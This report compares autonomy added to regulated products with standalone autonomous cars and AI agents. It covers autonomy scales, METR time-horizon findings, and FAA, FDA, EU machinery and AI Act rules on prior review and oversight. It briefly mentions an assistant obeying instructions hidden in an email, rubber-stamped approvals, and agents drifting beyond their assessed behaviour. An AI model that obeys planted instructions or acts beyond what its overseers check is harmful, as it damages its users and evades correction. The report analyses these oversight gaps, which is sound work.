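# Autonomy added to regulated products versus standalone autonomous systems: which leaves larger safety gaps

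## Two ways autonomy reaches the public, and what counts as a safety gap

Autonomy is the ability of a machine or program to act without step-by-step human direction. It reaches the public by two routes. In the first, called added autonomy, manufacturers add it to existing kinds of product that already have rules, such as cars, aircraft, medical devices, trading systems and office software. In the second, companies release it in new forms that work without the human operator whom the older rules assume, such as driverless taxis and standalone agents. A standalone agent is software released as an agent in its own right. It pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, and belongs to no established product category. Which route leaves the public less protected is an open question.

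### One trip in two cars

An owner crossing a city in a car with driver assistance sits at the wheel and switches the system on. The car then keeps its lane and its distance from the traffic ahead, but the owner must watch the road the whole way and remains responsible for the driving. If a truck has stopped across the lane and the system does not brake, the owner has to brake.

A passenger in a driverless taxi has no duty to watch anything, so the system has to detect the truck and stop or steer round it. Remote staff at the taxi company can advise the system about a closed street or an odd junction, but they cannot react fast enough to prevent a collision.

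Engineers describe the difference with a scale from SAE International, a standards body, which publishes it as J3016.

| Level | What the car does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or brakes briefly in an emergency | Drives |
| 1 | Controls steering or speed | Does the rest of the driving and watches the road |
| 2 (driver assistance) | Controls steering and speed together | Watches the road throughout and remains responsible |
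| 3 | Drives within set conditions, such as slow motorway traffic | May look away, but must take over on request |
| 4 (automated driving system) | Does all the driving within set conditions and stops safely if it cannot go on | Nothing, while those conditions hold |
| 5 | Does all the driving wherever a person could | Nothing |

A car's automation level describes how the manufacturer divides responsibility between the system and the driver, and it is a poor guide to how well the car drives. A Level 2 car may complete a whole trip without help, but it stays at Level 2 as long as the manufacturer requires the driver to supervise.

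Scales of this kind are older than self-driving cars. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which sorts companies' in-house agents by risk, traces such scales to a ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea vehicles. It treats J3016 as an example of how a scale can serve as a basis for both regulation and industry practice.

### One mailbox, two programs

The same contrast exists in software. Suppose an office worker comes back from leave to several hundred unread messages. An assistant inside the office suite can summarise a thread when the worker clicks on it and draft a reply, which the worker reads, corrects and sends. The worker could instead give a standalone agent access to the mailbox and a single instruction to clear the backlog and book whatever meetings people have asked for. The agent then reads the messages, sends answers, changes the calendar and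 fills in a form on a supplier's website.

If the assistant misinterprets a message, the worker has a chance to see the mistake before anyone else does, but the supplier may be the first to see the same mistake from the agent.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) of the University of Washington, offers the closest equivalent to the SAE levels for agents. It grades an agent by the role left to its user. The paper illustrates the scale with one imaginary agent, whose model, tools and computer stay the same, and one request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

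- **Operator (level 1).** The user plans the work, finds the sources and picks the data. The agent suggests search terms, summarises a page on request and completes lines of code.
- **Collaborator (level 2).** The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it. They divide the tasks between them, and the user can take over the agent's share at any time.
- **Consultant (level 3).** The agent plans and does the work, and comes to the user for expertise and preferences. The user can pause it and request changes, but may have no way to take over directly.
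- **Approver (level 4).** The agent works alone until it meets something it cannot resolve, such as a login screen, or an action that needs a signature.
- **Observer (level 5).** The user can read a log of what the agent is doing. The only control left is an emergency off-switch.

In the mailbox example, the worker is an operator when using the office assistant. With the standalone agent, the worker is an approver if the agent must ask before sending anything, and an observer if it does not.

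The numbers on the two scales do not correspond. A Level 2 driver most resembles Feng's collaborator, who can also take over at any moment. But the driver may have only a second or two to correct an error, while a collaborator who notices a bad paragraph can fix it hours later.

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while an agent that can only run a calculator has a great deal if it works unsupervised in the background all day. How dangerous an agent is therefore depends on its tools as well as the user's role.

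The scale has a weakness that directly affects safety, as its designers acknowledge. It describes the role that the developer has assigned to the user, who may be doing something else. An approver who clicks "yes" to every request is in practice an observer. Feng and colleagues list this rubber-stamping among the unsolved problems of level 4, and add that levels 4 and 5 carry similar risks when a simple approval is the only safeguard against a risky result.

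### How much work an agent can do alone

The observer's role would matter little if agents could manage only a few minutes' work. The usual measure of how long a task agents can complete comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR gives agents tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long each would take a human expert. It then fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to that time. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

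*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the horizon measure, found that the best models had a horizon of around 50 minutes in March 2025 and that it had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the figures for METR in November. By then, the best models could finish tasks with checkable answers that take a human expert about a full working week, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

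METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures the difficulty of a task in human hours, not how long an agent can run unattended, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. This may be worse for a supervisor than a long unattended run, because an agent can produce a week's worth of expert work in much less than a week, and somebody then has to check it.

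A 50% success rate is also a low bar for letting a system run unsupervised, and the failures are concentrated in certain tasks. METR tested an agent running on GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, on tasks of roughly that length. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of them and failed every time on another third, so rerunning such an agent after a failure will often not help.

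METR's time horizon trend looks solid. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Real work also appears to be harder for agents than METR's tidy tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how the company's own researchers use agents. The agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). In METR's tests, agents reach a similar success rate, 50%, on tasks at least ten times as long, though the tasks and models differ, so the ratio is rough. The gap is wider at an 80% success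 rate. Faisal relays a calculation by the investor Ramez Naam, based on the companies' internal data, that puts the 80% horizon for real tasks at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google.

### Where the routes blur

Some products start on one route and end on the other. A manufacturer can sell a car with driver assistance, improve the software over several years, then send an update that removes the need for a driver. Tesla came close to this in June 2025, when it opened a taxi service in Austin, Texas, with the Model Y, which it also sells to private buyers with driver assistance. Tesla employees rode in the cars at first to monitor them. Waymo, the largest US operator of driverless taxis, built much of its fleet from Jaguars that still have a steering wheel and pedals.

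The two routes therefore differ in whether the maker relies on a human operator, whatever the machine looks like. A car is a case of added autonomy as long as its maker relies on a driver to supervise. Once the maker stops relying on one, the car is a standalone autonomous system, even if it still has driver controls.

Office software gains autonomy less visibly. Feng and colleagues gave Microsoft Copilot as their example of a tool that leaves the user as operator. Microsoft also offers Copilot Studio, which businesses use to build agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) includes it among 30 products, alongside ChatGPT Agent. If a vendor lets the assistant in its mail program send messages unprompted, the assistant can do the same damage as a standalone agent that sends them. This is still added autonomy, because the mail program is an established product subject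 to contracts, data-protection duties and administrator settings. These controls are much weaker than the rules for cars, and no safety regulator approves mail programs.

Such changes are a problem for any system that examines a product only once. Ning and Ding (2026), in *Beyond Tools and Persons*, propose that regulators reclassify robots and agents after every major software update, after a set period in use (they suggest 12 months), and when users report a marked change in how people relate to the system. The case for re-examining a product after an update does not depend on their categories, which are based largely on how deeply a machine enters people's social lives and are of little use for judging a braking fault. Feng and colleagues, approaching the problem from engineering, similarly propose certificates that would cap an agent's autonomy level and would lapse if the developer gave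 the agent a new tool or moved it to a new environment.

### The four checks

Four checks stand between a hazard and the public, and they apply to both routes:

- **Prior review:** someone examines evidence of safety before release.
- **Supervision:** a person is able to notice a failure and intervene.
- **Failure reporting:** someone outside the company learns of failures.
- **Correction:** someone can order a stop, a fix or a recall.

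A safety gap is a hazard for which at least one of these is missing or does not work.

Ordinary car brakes are an example of a closed safety gap. In the United States, a federal standard sets maximum stopping distances, including for a car whose hydraulic system has partly failed, and the carmaker must certify that each model complies before selling it. In Europe, an approval authority must approve the model first. On the road, the driver supervises the brakes. A worn or leaking brake usually gives some sign, such as a soft pedal, a noise or a warning lamp, and the parking brake is a second way to stop. Owners can complain to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, and a carmaker that finds a safety defect must notify the agency within five working days. NHTSA can order a recall, and the carmaker must then fix the fault for free.

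A safety gap is closed when a failure is likely to become known and somebody has the power to act on it. A product with a closed gap can still fail and kill people, as brakes do. A product with a good accident record can still have a wide gap if nobody outside the company would hear about its failures or could stop them. A gap is larger when more of the checks are missing for the same hazard, and when the hazard can injure more people or injure them more severely.

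### Two rival expectations

One view is that standalone systems leave the larger safety gaps because the institutions to oversee them have yet to be built. If a standalone agent empties the wrong mailbox, no regulator comparable to those for existing products is there to deal with it. A car with a new steering function is still a car, so a regulator with engineers, legal powers and decades of crash data already has authority over it. Manufacturers can trace owners for a recall, and courts have long practice in deciding who pays. There is often a trained person present, such as a pilot or a clinician, who knew the product before the new function was added and can tell when it goes wrong. Ning and Ding consider product-safety law well suited to machines whose effects are bounded and whose failures trace back to a particular technical fault, and much added autonomy fits that description.

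The opposing expectation is that adding autonomy to a familiar product hides new hazards. The old product's approval may cover a function that nobody examined with the same care, and buyers extend their trust in the product to that function. The person nominally in charge may also be poorly placed to step in when the system fails, because people who watch a system work well for months tend to check it less, which psychologists call automation complacency. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and measures, warns of over-reliance even at the lowest level of agent autonomy. Product liability law also assumes that manufacturers control what they make, and Ning and Ding argue that this assumption weakens as systems adapt after sale. The developer of a standalone system, by contrast, cannot leave the hard cases to a driver and has to make the system work alone, as Waymo has done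 with crash rates below those of human drivers in its published comparisons.

Much of this disagreement is about facts. A recall power does little if the regulator never hears of the failure, and a driver who cannnotice the stopped truck in time adds little safety. Whether an old check still works on a new function can vary between products, and between checks on the same product.

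## Legal rules when autonomy is added to an approved product

The law usually sets a threshold above which a change to an approved product must go back to the regulator. Makers can carry out smaller changes with little or no outside review. How well prior review protects against the risks of added autonomy therefore depends on where the threshold lies and who decides whether a change has crossed it.

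### Aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft design by issuing a type certificate. A maker that wants to change its design applies for an amended type certificate. Another company that wants to change the design, such as an electronics firm adding its autopilot, applies for a supplemental type certificate.

The FAA (2000) rewrote its rule on changes to approved products because manufacturers were introducing fewer completely new designs and more products with several changes to old ones. The agency later explained in *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013) that small approved changes had accumulated until aircraft differed significantly from the original.

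The changed product rule, 14 CFR 21.101, has a strict default. The change, and every area of the aircraft that it affects, must meet the safety standards in force on the day of the application. The text in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, under *Designation of applicable regulations*, lets the applicant use older standards if:

- the FAA finds that the change is not significant;
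- the change does not affect the area concerned; or
- the newer standard would add little to safety or would be impractical.

A change is automatically significant if it alters the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or if it invalidates the assumptions behind the original certificate. New automation usually leaves the shape and structure unchanged, so the assumptions matter most. A certificate may assume, for example, that two pilots share the work and that one will respond to a certain warning within a few seconds. The FAA must also consider earlier changes together with the new one, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to divide a big change into small ones. If a feature is too novel for existing standards to cover, the FAA writes special conditions for it.

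Even a significant change does not require certifying the whole aircraft again. The FAA explained in 2013 that an applicant has to evaluate only the change and its effect on the product. Under a separate rule, *Changes requiring a new type certificate*, a maker needs a new certificate only if the change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate compliance almost from the beginning.

The Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee's *Addendum to Final Report* (2026) best shows how these categories apply to automation. The committee, which the FAA set up in 2024 to advise it on the rule, sorted a long list of example changes into the categories. Its classifications are recommendations, though many repeat existing FAA guidance.

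| Added function | Small aeroplanes | Airliners |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | Not significant, unless the aeroplane was unsuitable for instrument flight | Either, depending on the new failures it could cause |
| Autothrottle | Not significant | No entry |
| Autoland | Significant | Significant, unless the original design provided for it |
| Emergency autoland | Not significant | No entry |
| Change in crew size | Significant if it means a complete rearrangement of the flight deck or more work for the pilot | Significant if the crew becomes smaller |
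| Highly complex systems, such as full autonomy | New type certificate | No entry |

Autoland and emergency autoland both land the aeroplane without a pilot's help. The committee puts emergency autoland in the lower category because it assumes that the pilot is incapacitated and that nobody will use the function in normal flight. This is sensible if the assumption holds, because an automated landing is better than having nobody able to land the aeroplane, but a design review cannot guarantee that pilots will use the function only in an emergency.

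An airliner maker can also reduce later review by planning for a function in the original design. If that design included provisions for autoland, the committee would treat activating it later as not significant, because the certification assumptions should be the same. The FAA will have considered the function once, but perhaps years before any crew relied on it.

The FAA decides whether a change is significant, but the maker's own staff can do much of the checking that follows. Federal law lets the agency delegate examination, testing, inspection and the issuing of certificates to qualified private persons. At Boeing, a unit inside the company does this work on the FAA's behalf. In July 2026 the FAA (2026) allowed that unit to resume issuing airworthiness certificates for all 737 MAX and 787 aeroplanes. These certificates confirm that an individual aeroplane is safe to operate when it leaves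 production, and are separate from approval of the design.

Inquiries after the Boeing 737 MAX crashes raised concerns about the FAA's delegation of certification work, amended designs and assumptions about how pilots react in an emergency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*. The FAA now may not delegate findings of compliance for any airliner feature whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous until it has reviewed and validated the human-factors assumptions itself, according to the statute as published by FindLaw. Tasks that the FAA considers routine are exempt. Few other product laws require a government reviewer to check the maker's assumptions about the person in charge.

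Airliner standards also require the maker to show that a trained crew can use the flight-deck equipment safely and manage foreseeable mistakes. The FAA added that requirement in 2013, so a change to an older design may not have to meet it if the FAA finds that the change is not significant.

### Cars

Carmakers in the United States certify their own vehicles against the federal standards (self-certification), so they need no equivalent of a type certificate. NHTSA buys some models afterwards and tests them.

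The system works reasonably well for brakes, because the maker and NHTSA can both measure stopping distance. But no federal standard sets performance requirements for Level 2 driver assistance. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026) found that the United States has no standardised way to evaluate the safety of systems at Levels 2 to 4. Universities, research institutes and developers have not agreed on a method either.

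A carmaker that adds automatic lane changes to a Level 2 system has no standard to certify the new function against. It can build the function into new cars or send it to cars already on the road as an over-the-air update. US law forbids carmakers to knowingly disable equipment that a safety standard requires, but they do not have to show NHTSA an update before sending it.

In the United States, NHTSA does not review the function before it is in use, but has strong powers to correct problems afterward. It can investigate a suspected defect and order a recall if the function creates an unreasonable risk, even where no standard exists. The maker can often deliver the fix over the air.

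In a March 2026 report, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes but cannot regulate, criticised insufficient federal oversight of partial driving automation (NTSB, 2026). It also criticised the lack of federal requirements for recording data and the overall lack of federal guidelines for putting such systems into cars. It recommended performance standards for the systems' safety features and better driver monitoring, according to the NTSB's announcement.

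Countries that apply UN Regulation 171, including the members of the European Union, require type approval for the same kind of system. The regulation has been in force since September 2024 and calls these systems "driver control assistance systems". Before selling a car with such a system, a carmaker must give a national approval authority its safety documentation and submit the system to tests on a track and on public roads. The system must monitor whether the driver is paying attention, give stronger warnings if the driver is not, and stop the car if the driver never responds. After approval, the carmaker must keep monitoring the system in use and report safety-critical events.

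Another UN rule, Regulation 156, covers updates. If an update would affect something the authority has approved, the maker must have the approval extended before releasing it. The same lane-change update could go out overnight to cars in Texas but would have to wait for approval in Germany.

Type approval closes part of the gap, because the authority can confirm that the car detects when a driver has looked away and gives its warnings on time. A driver who is looking at the road but not paying attention is much harder to detect, and the approval tests reveal little about how quickly such a driver would take over.

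### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most medium-risk devices by comparison with older ones. This includes most software that analyses medical scans. The maker has to show substantial equivalence to a device already on the market, called the predicate, and the review follows these steps:

1. The maker names a predicate.
2. The FDA compares the intended uses. If they differ, the new device is not equivalent.
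3. The FDA compares the technology, such as the design, the energy source and the software. If there are no differences, the device is equivalent.
4. If the technology differs, the FDA considers whether the differences raise different questions of safety or effectiveness. If they do, the device is not equivalent.
5. If they do not, the FDA examines the maker's data to see whether the new device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate.

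A device that fails the FDA's test of substantial equivalence to a device already on the market goes into the highest risk class by default. Its maker must then file a full approval application or use the De Novo route, which lets the FDA assess a new type of low- or medium-risk device on its own merits.

More autonomy can make a device fail at step 2 or step 4. Software that marks suspicious spots for a radiologist has a different use from software that gives a result with no specialist involved. In 2018 the FDA used the De Novo route to authorise IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease without a specialist reading the images. IDx-DR could then serve as a predicate, and in 2020 the FDA cleared a competitor, EyeArt, by comparison with it. The first autonomous device of a kind therefore receives a fuller examination than later ones.

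The substantial equivalence test can show that a device is as good as its predicate, but it may miss a weakness that the two share, such as a tendency for clinicians to accept the software's answer too readily.

After a device is on sale, its maker first decides whether a change must go to the FDA. The maker must submit the change if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it is a major change in the intended use. If the maker concludes that neither applies, it keeps a written record of its reasons, which the FDA may not see until an inspection.

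AI software strains this arrangement because developers may want to retrain it several times a year. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA power to authorise a predetermined change control plan, which approves future changes in advance. FDA guidance asks for three things in a plan for AI software:

- a description of the changes that the maker intends to make;
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, with the results that each version must achieve; and
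- an assessment of their benefits and risks.

Suppose a company sells software that detects strokes on brain scans. Its plan could allow it to retrain the software on images from new scanners, as long as each version still finds at least a set share of the strokes in a fixed collection of test scans. The company could release each version that meets this requirement without making another submission. A change outside the plan would fall under the ordinary rules.

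Changes made under a plan must keep the device within its intended use, so a plan is a poor way to turn software that advises a clinician into software that acts alone. It is harder to tell whether smaller steps towards autonomy stay within that use. A plan also makes safety depend heavily on the test protocol, because the FDA agrees to the protocol beforehand and does not review each result before release. If the test scans come from large hospitals, a version that does badly in small clinics could still pass.

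Some FDA reviews, but not all, consider how people use a device. When a mistake in use could cause serious harm, the agency expects makers to watch representative users try the device in simulated conditions. For some image-reading software, makers compare clinicians' results with and without it. These studies can reveal a confusing screen but are less likely to detect automation complacency, which takes longer to develop.

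### Machinery

The EU Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027, covers products from woodworking machines to warehouse robots. It introduces a legal definition of "substantial modification", which can be physical or digital. All of the following must be true:

- Someone modifies the machine after it has gone on the market or into service.
- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan the modification.
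- The modification creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
- The machine then needs new guards or protective devices that involve changing its safety control system, or extra measures to keep it stable or strong enough.

If a warehouse fits a self-driving kit to an ordinary forklift truck, there is no longer a driver to look out for people on foot. The truck therefore needs scanners that can stop it, and the installer has to connect them to the safety controls. This is a substantial modification, so whoever carries it out takes on the duties of a manufacturer and must reassess the truck's safety, prepare the documents and declare that it complies.

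The definition would not apply if the truck's original maker had planned the self-driving mode and later sent it as an update. The maker's first assessment should have covered the mode, but it may have been based on an early version of the software. The FAA committee's treatment of autoland and the FDA's change control plans have the same weakness, although in both cases a government agency reviews the original plan, while most machinery makers assess their own products.

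The regulation is stricter about machine learning. An independent testing organisation, called a notified body in EU law, must assess any safety function that depends on a system that changes its own behaviour through machine learning. Autonomous mobile machines must also, where relevant, give a human supervisor information and a way to stop them remotely. The regulation does not require a test of whether a supervisor will stop a machine in time after hours of watching several.

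### Annex I of the EU AI Act

In addition to these product laws, the EU AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, covering risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. AI in a regulated product is high-risk if the product law requires a third-party assessment and the AI is either a safety component or the product itself.

How the AI Act applies to a product depends on which section of Annex I covers it. Makers of Section A products must comply directly with the Act's requirements, as well as with the product law. For Section B products, almost none of the Act applies directly. Instead, the European Commission is supposed to write equivalent requirements into the product laws.

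- **Medical devices** are in Section A. A notified body that already assesses the device can assess compliance with the AI Act too.
- **Machinery** was in Section A until July 2026 and is now in Section B.
- **Aircraft** are in Section B. The Commission must take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules on AI safety components in aviation.
- **Cars** are also in Section B, so type approval, including approval under UN Regulation 171, remains the main form of review.

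The Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the Act by moving machinery from Section A to point 21 of Section B. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* describes the practical effect as an exclusion from the Act's technical obligations.

The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk requirements, because the technical standards and national authorities needed to apply them were not ready. It has been in force since 27 July 2026, as Lewis Silkin (2026), a law firm, notes. The requirements now apply from:

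- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring. EU documents often call these systems "stand-alone", but the word refers to their legal category and does not mean that they are standalone agents.
- **2 August 2028** for AI in regulated products.

A maker that has lawfully sold even one unit of a type and model before the new requirements apply can also keep selling identical units without meeting them. A significant design change ends this exemption. Adding autonomy to a Section A product after August 2028 would probably count as such a change, but a maker that released the same function a month earlier could keep selling the product unchanged.

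A new definition may narrow the Act's reach further. Under it, an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. The recitals, which explain a law's purpose, exclude systems meant solely for automation, convenience or user assistance, so a maker could try to avoid the rules by describing an autonomous function as a convenience. But the definition also includes any component whose failure endangers people or property, which should still cover a dangerous function whatever the maker calls it. Regulators and courts will have to settle how this failure test and the exclusion interact.

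Negotiators disagreed about how much to leave to product law. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that disputes over Annex I delayed a deal expected in late April. Supporters of the machinery exclusion argued that applying the AI Act on top of existing safety law would duplicate rules and hinder innovation, according to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #34* (2026). This argument has some force, because an authority that knows industrial presses is better placed than a general AI regulator to decide how quickly a press must stop, and a maker gains nothing from documenting the same sensor twice.

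Recital 37 of the Omnibus describes the AI Act as a complement to product law that deals with risks specific to AI, such as unpredictable model behaviour, poor robustness and vulnerability to attack. Makers can add the checks for these risks to the risk and quality systems they already run. If product law has no test for unpredictable behaviour, removing the AI Act's test reduces paperwork but also leaves that risk untested.

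Whether product law will gain requirements equivalent to the AI Act's matters more than who inspects the machine. For machinery, this is fairly likely as the law is written. The Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's main requirements for high-risk systems, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The Official Journal text makes this a duty, although Freshfields describes it as a power. If the Commission is late, machinery will have neither the AI Act's requirements nor equivalent ones. The aviation amendments contain no such deadline, and under the Omnibus the other laws in Section B are expected to incorporate equivalent requirements only "in due course".

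Section A products could also face fewer AI Act requirements in practice. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where makers of these products can skip parts of the Act because product law already gives equal protection. How much this removes from the rules for medical devices will depend on how strictly the Commission judges whether the protection is equal.

### Office software

No regulator approves office software, so a vendor that lets its mail assistant send replies unprompted has no type certificate to amend and no predicate device to compare the assistant with. The vendor decides whether the function is ready and whether to switch it on by default.

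Annex I of the AI Act does not list the suite, and the Act's high-risk requirements will not apply to a general assistant unless it has a listed use, such as ranking job applicants. Since August 2026 the Act has required providers to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. Three other EU laws cover parts of the problem.

**The Cyber Resilience Act** sets security requirements for software and connected devices. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, with an early warning within 24 hours. The main requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will assess most products themselves, and will have to reassess a product if a change affects its compliance with the security requirements or alters its intended purpose. The Act covers online functions that an installed program needs,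 but may not cover a service that runs entirely in a browser.

The Act could help if an attacker hid instructions in an email and the assistant obeyed them. It would do little if the assistant misread a genuine email and canceled the wrong order, because nobody would have breached its security.

**The revised Product Liability Directive** will apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It confirms that software is a product and that a manufacturer can be liable for a defect introduced by an update, even if the victim cannot prove negligence. Victims can claim for injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that they do not use professionally, so someone could claim if an assistant deleted their family photographs. The directive does not cover a company whose assistant deletes its business records or loses it a customer, and the company has to rely on its contract with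 the vendor.

**Data protection law** has applied in its present form since May 2018. Before using personal data in a way that is likely to endanger people's rights, an employer must assess the risks. It must also report most data breaches within 72 hours, and the data protection authority can order it to stop using the data. The risk assessment is the nearest thing to prior review that the mail assistant will face, but the employer carries it out, usually with less information than the vendor has. It also covers only the use of personal data, not whether the assistant's actions are correct.

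These rules may change again. A separate package on data and cybersecurity was still under negotiation in July 2026, and Freshfields expected agreement in the first half of 2027.

Office software is therefore more like US driver assistance than like an aircraft, because in both cases the maker releases the function on its own judgement. But an agency can recall a car for being unsafe, while authorities can act against a software vendor mainly over security or personal data.

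| Sector | What triggers a fresh review | Who decides | Does anyone test human supervision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft (US) | A significant change, such as one that invalidates the original certification assumptions | The FAA, with some compliance checks delegated to the maker | Yes, including crew workload; the FAA must validate human-factors assumptions before delegating work on critical airliner features |
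| Cars (US) | Nothing before release, for driver assistance | The carmaker | No federal test |
| Cars (UN Regulation 171) | A new system, or an update that affects the approval | The national approval authority | In part: tests cover the system that monitors the driver |
| Medical devices (US) | A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or a major change in intended use, unless an authorised plan covers it | The maker at first, then the FDA | Sometimes, in studies before release |
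| Machinery (EU, from January 2027) | An unplanned modification that adds risk and requires new protective measures | Whoever modifies the machine | No, though some machines must let a supervisor stop them |
| AI in Section A products, such as medical devices (EU, from August 2028) | A significant design change to an exempt model, or a substantial modification outside the original assessment | The maker, with a notified body where product law requires one | The design must allow oversight, but the Act sets no standard test of the person |
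| Office software (EU) | No safety trigger; from December 2027, a change that affects security compliance or intended purpose | The vendor | No |

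## Legal rules for standalone agents and cars without driver controls

When a maker adds autonomy to an approved product, the regulator can compare the new version with the one it approved. A standalone agent has no earlier approval, so its developer and the regulator must first work out what kind of product it is. In the European Union, the same agent can be subject to almost no safety rules or some of the strictest, depending on its intended use.

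### How EU law classifies an agent

The EU AI Act has no legal category for agents. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, explain that legislators chose a broad definition of "AI system" so that they would not have to rewrite it whenever the technology changed. An agent falls within that definition, as a chatbot or a credit-scoring program does. The Act then makes three assumptions that come from product safety law:

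- The provider, meaning the company that develops the system, can state its intended purpose, and that purpose shows how risky it is.
- The provider can assess the system before release, and the assessment stays valid until someone substantially modifies the system.
- The provider and the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, can divide the duties between them.

These assumptions work for a program that reads number plates but work poorly for an agent, because its user can give it new kinds of tasks at any time and it chooses its own tools as it works.

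Intended purpose matters most, because the Act's demanding requirements apply only to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would make it harder for developers to avoid those requirements by never mentioning a risky use. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain that under the draft a general-purpose system is high-risk unless its provider excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant material, including instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer alone is not enough if that material shows such uses are feasible and foreseeable.

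Putting a person in charge of a system does not change its classification, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. The draft guidelines treat several agents that feed information into one decision as a single system, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026). Foreseeable misuse does not by itself become part of a system's intended purpose. A month before the draft appeared, Nannini and colleagues had advised developers to ask which uses were reasonably foreseeable, which is a broader test.

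The guidelines will not be binding. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, though national authorities are expected to follow the Commission's view. Classification is hard even for simpler systems. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a 2023 study, done before the Act was final, in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI.

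### One agent, three jobs

Suppose a private clinic in Belgium subscribes to a general-purpose agent. In one afternoon, the same software books a doctor's trip to a conference, screens applicants for a receptionist job and answers patients' messages.

| Job | EU duties that begin | Who carries them |
|---|---|---|
| Booking travel | Telling people that they are dealing with AI; protecting personal data and the confidentiality of email | The developer for the disclosure, mainly the clinic for the data |
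| Screening applicants | Limits on fully automated decisions now; the AI Act's high-risk requirements from 2 December 2027 | The developer as provider and the clinic as deployer, unless the clinic has become the provider |
| Answering patients | Stricter protection of health data now; if the agent has a medical purpose, medical device law now and the AI Act's high-risk requirements from 2 August 2028 | The clinic for the data, the manufacturer for the device |

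When an AI agent that books travel exchanges messages with a hotel clerk, the clerk has a right to know that it is an AI system. This right took effect on 2 August 2026, as Piñeiro reported in *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* (2026). No EU law requires anyone to check beforehand that the agent books the right flight. The EU's General Product Safety Regulation requires consumer products to be safe, but Nannini and colleagues conclude that it probably does not cover software sold on its own. The Cyber Resilience Act covers more software but only addresses security. An agent that is not high-risk can therefore harm people in normal operation without breaching any safety requirement that applies before release.

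The Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use. From December 2027, the provider of a hiring system must meet the high-risk requirements, assess the system's compliance itself and register the system in an EU database. Among the listed uses, the Act requires an outside assessor only in some biometric cases. The clinic, as deployer, must follow the instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the system, monitor it and suspend it if a risk appears.

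If the developer excluded hiring from the agent's purposes and the clinic uses it for hiring anyway, the clinic becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties for software it did not write. Since the Digital Omnibus amended the Act, the original developer must give such a customer documents, information about known failure modes and access for testing. But Gardhouse and colleagues note that the developer owes no such help if it clearly specified that customers should not turn its system into a high-risk one. An exclusion that keeps the developer outside the high-risk rules can therefore leave the clinic without the information it needs to follow them.

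An agent that tells patients when their appointments are handles health data, which data protection law guards more strictly than travel plans. It is not a medical device unless its developer intends it to suggest diagnoses or treatment. Medical device law usually requires an independent body to assess such software before sale, and when it does, the AI Act treats the software as high-risk.

A patient may ask an agent about an appointment and then ask whether to take another tablet. If the agent answers both questions, its function has become medical, but its legal status still depends mainly on the purpose its manufacturer gave it. This change involves no update or new sale that would prompt the developer or an authority to review the agent again.

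### An assessment made once

The AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Nannini and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an agent's behaviour can change after release:

- **Planned adaptation.** The agent picks from a known set of tools or uses information from earlier in a conversation. If the provider tested and documented this, it is not a modification.
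- **Continued learning.** The agent's model is retrained on data from its users. This may be a substantial modification if the first assessment did not cover it.
- **Unplanned drift.** The agent finds new ways to combine its tools, or builds up a memory that gradually changes how it works. There may be no single moment at which the modification took place.

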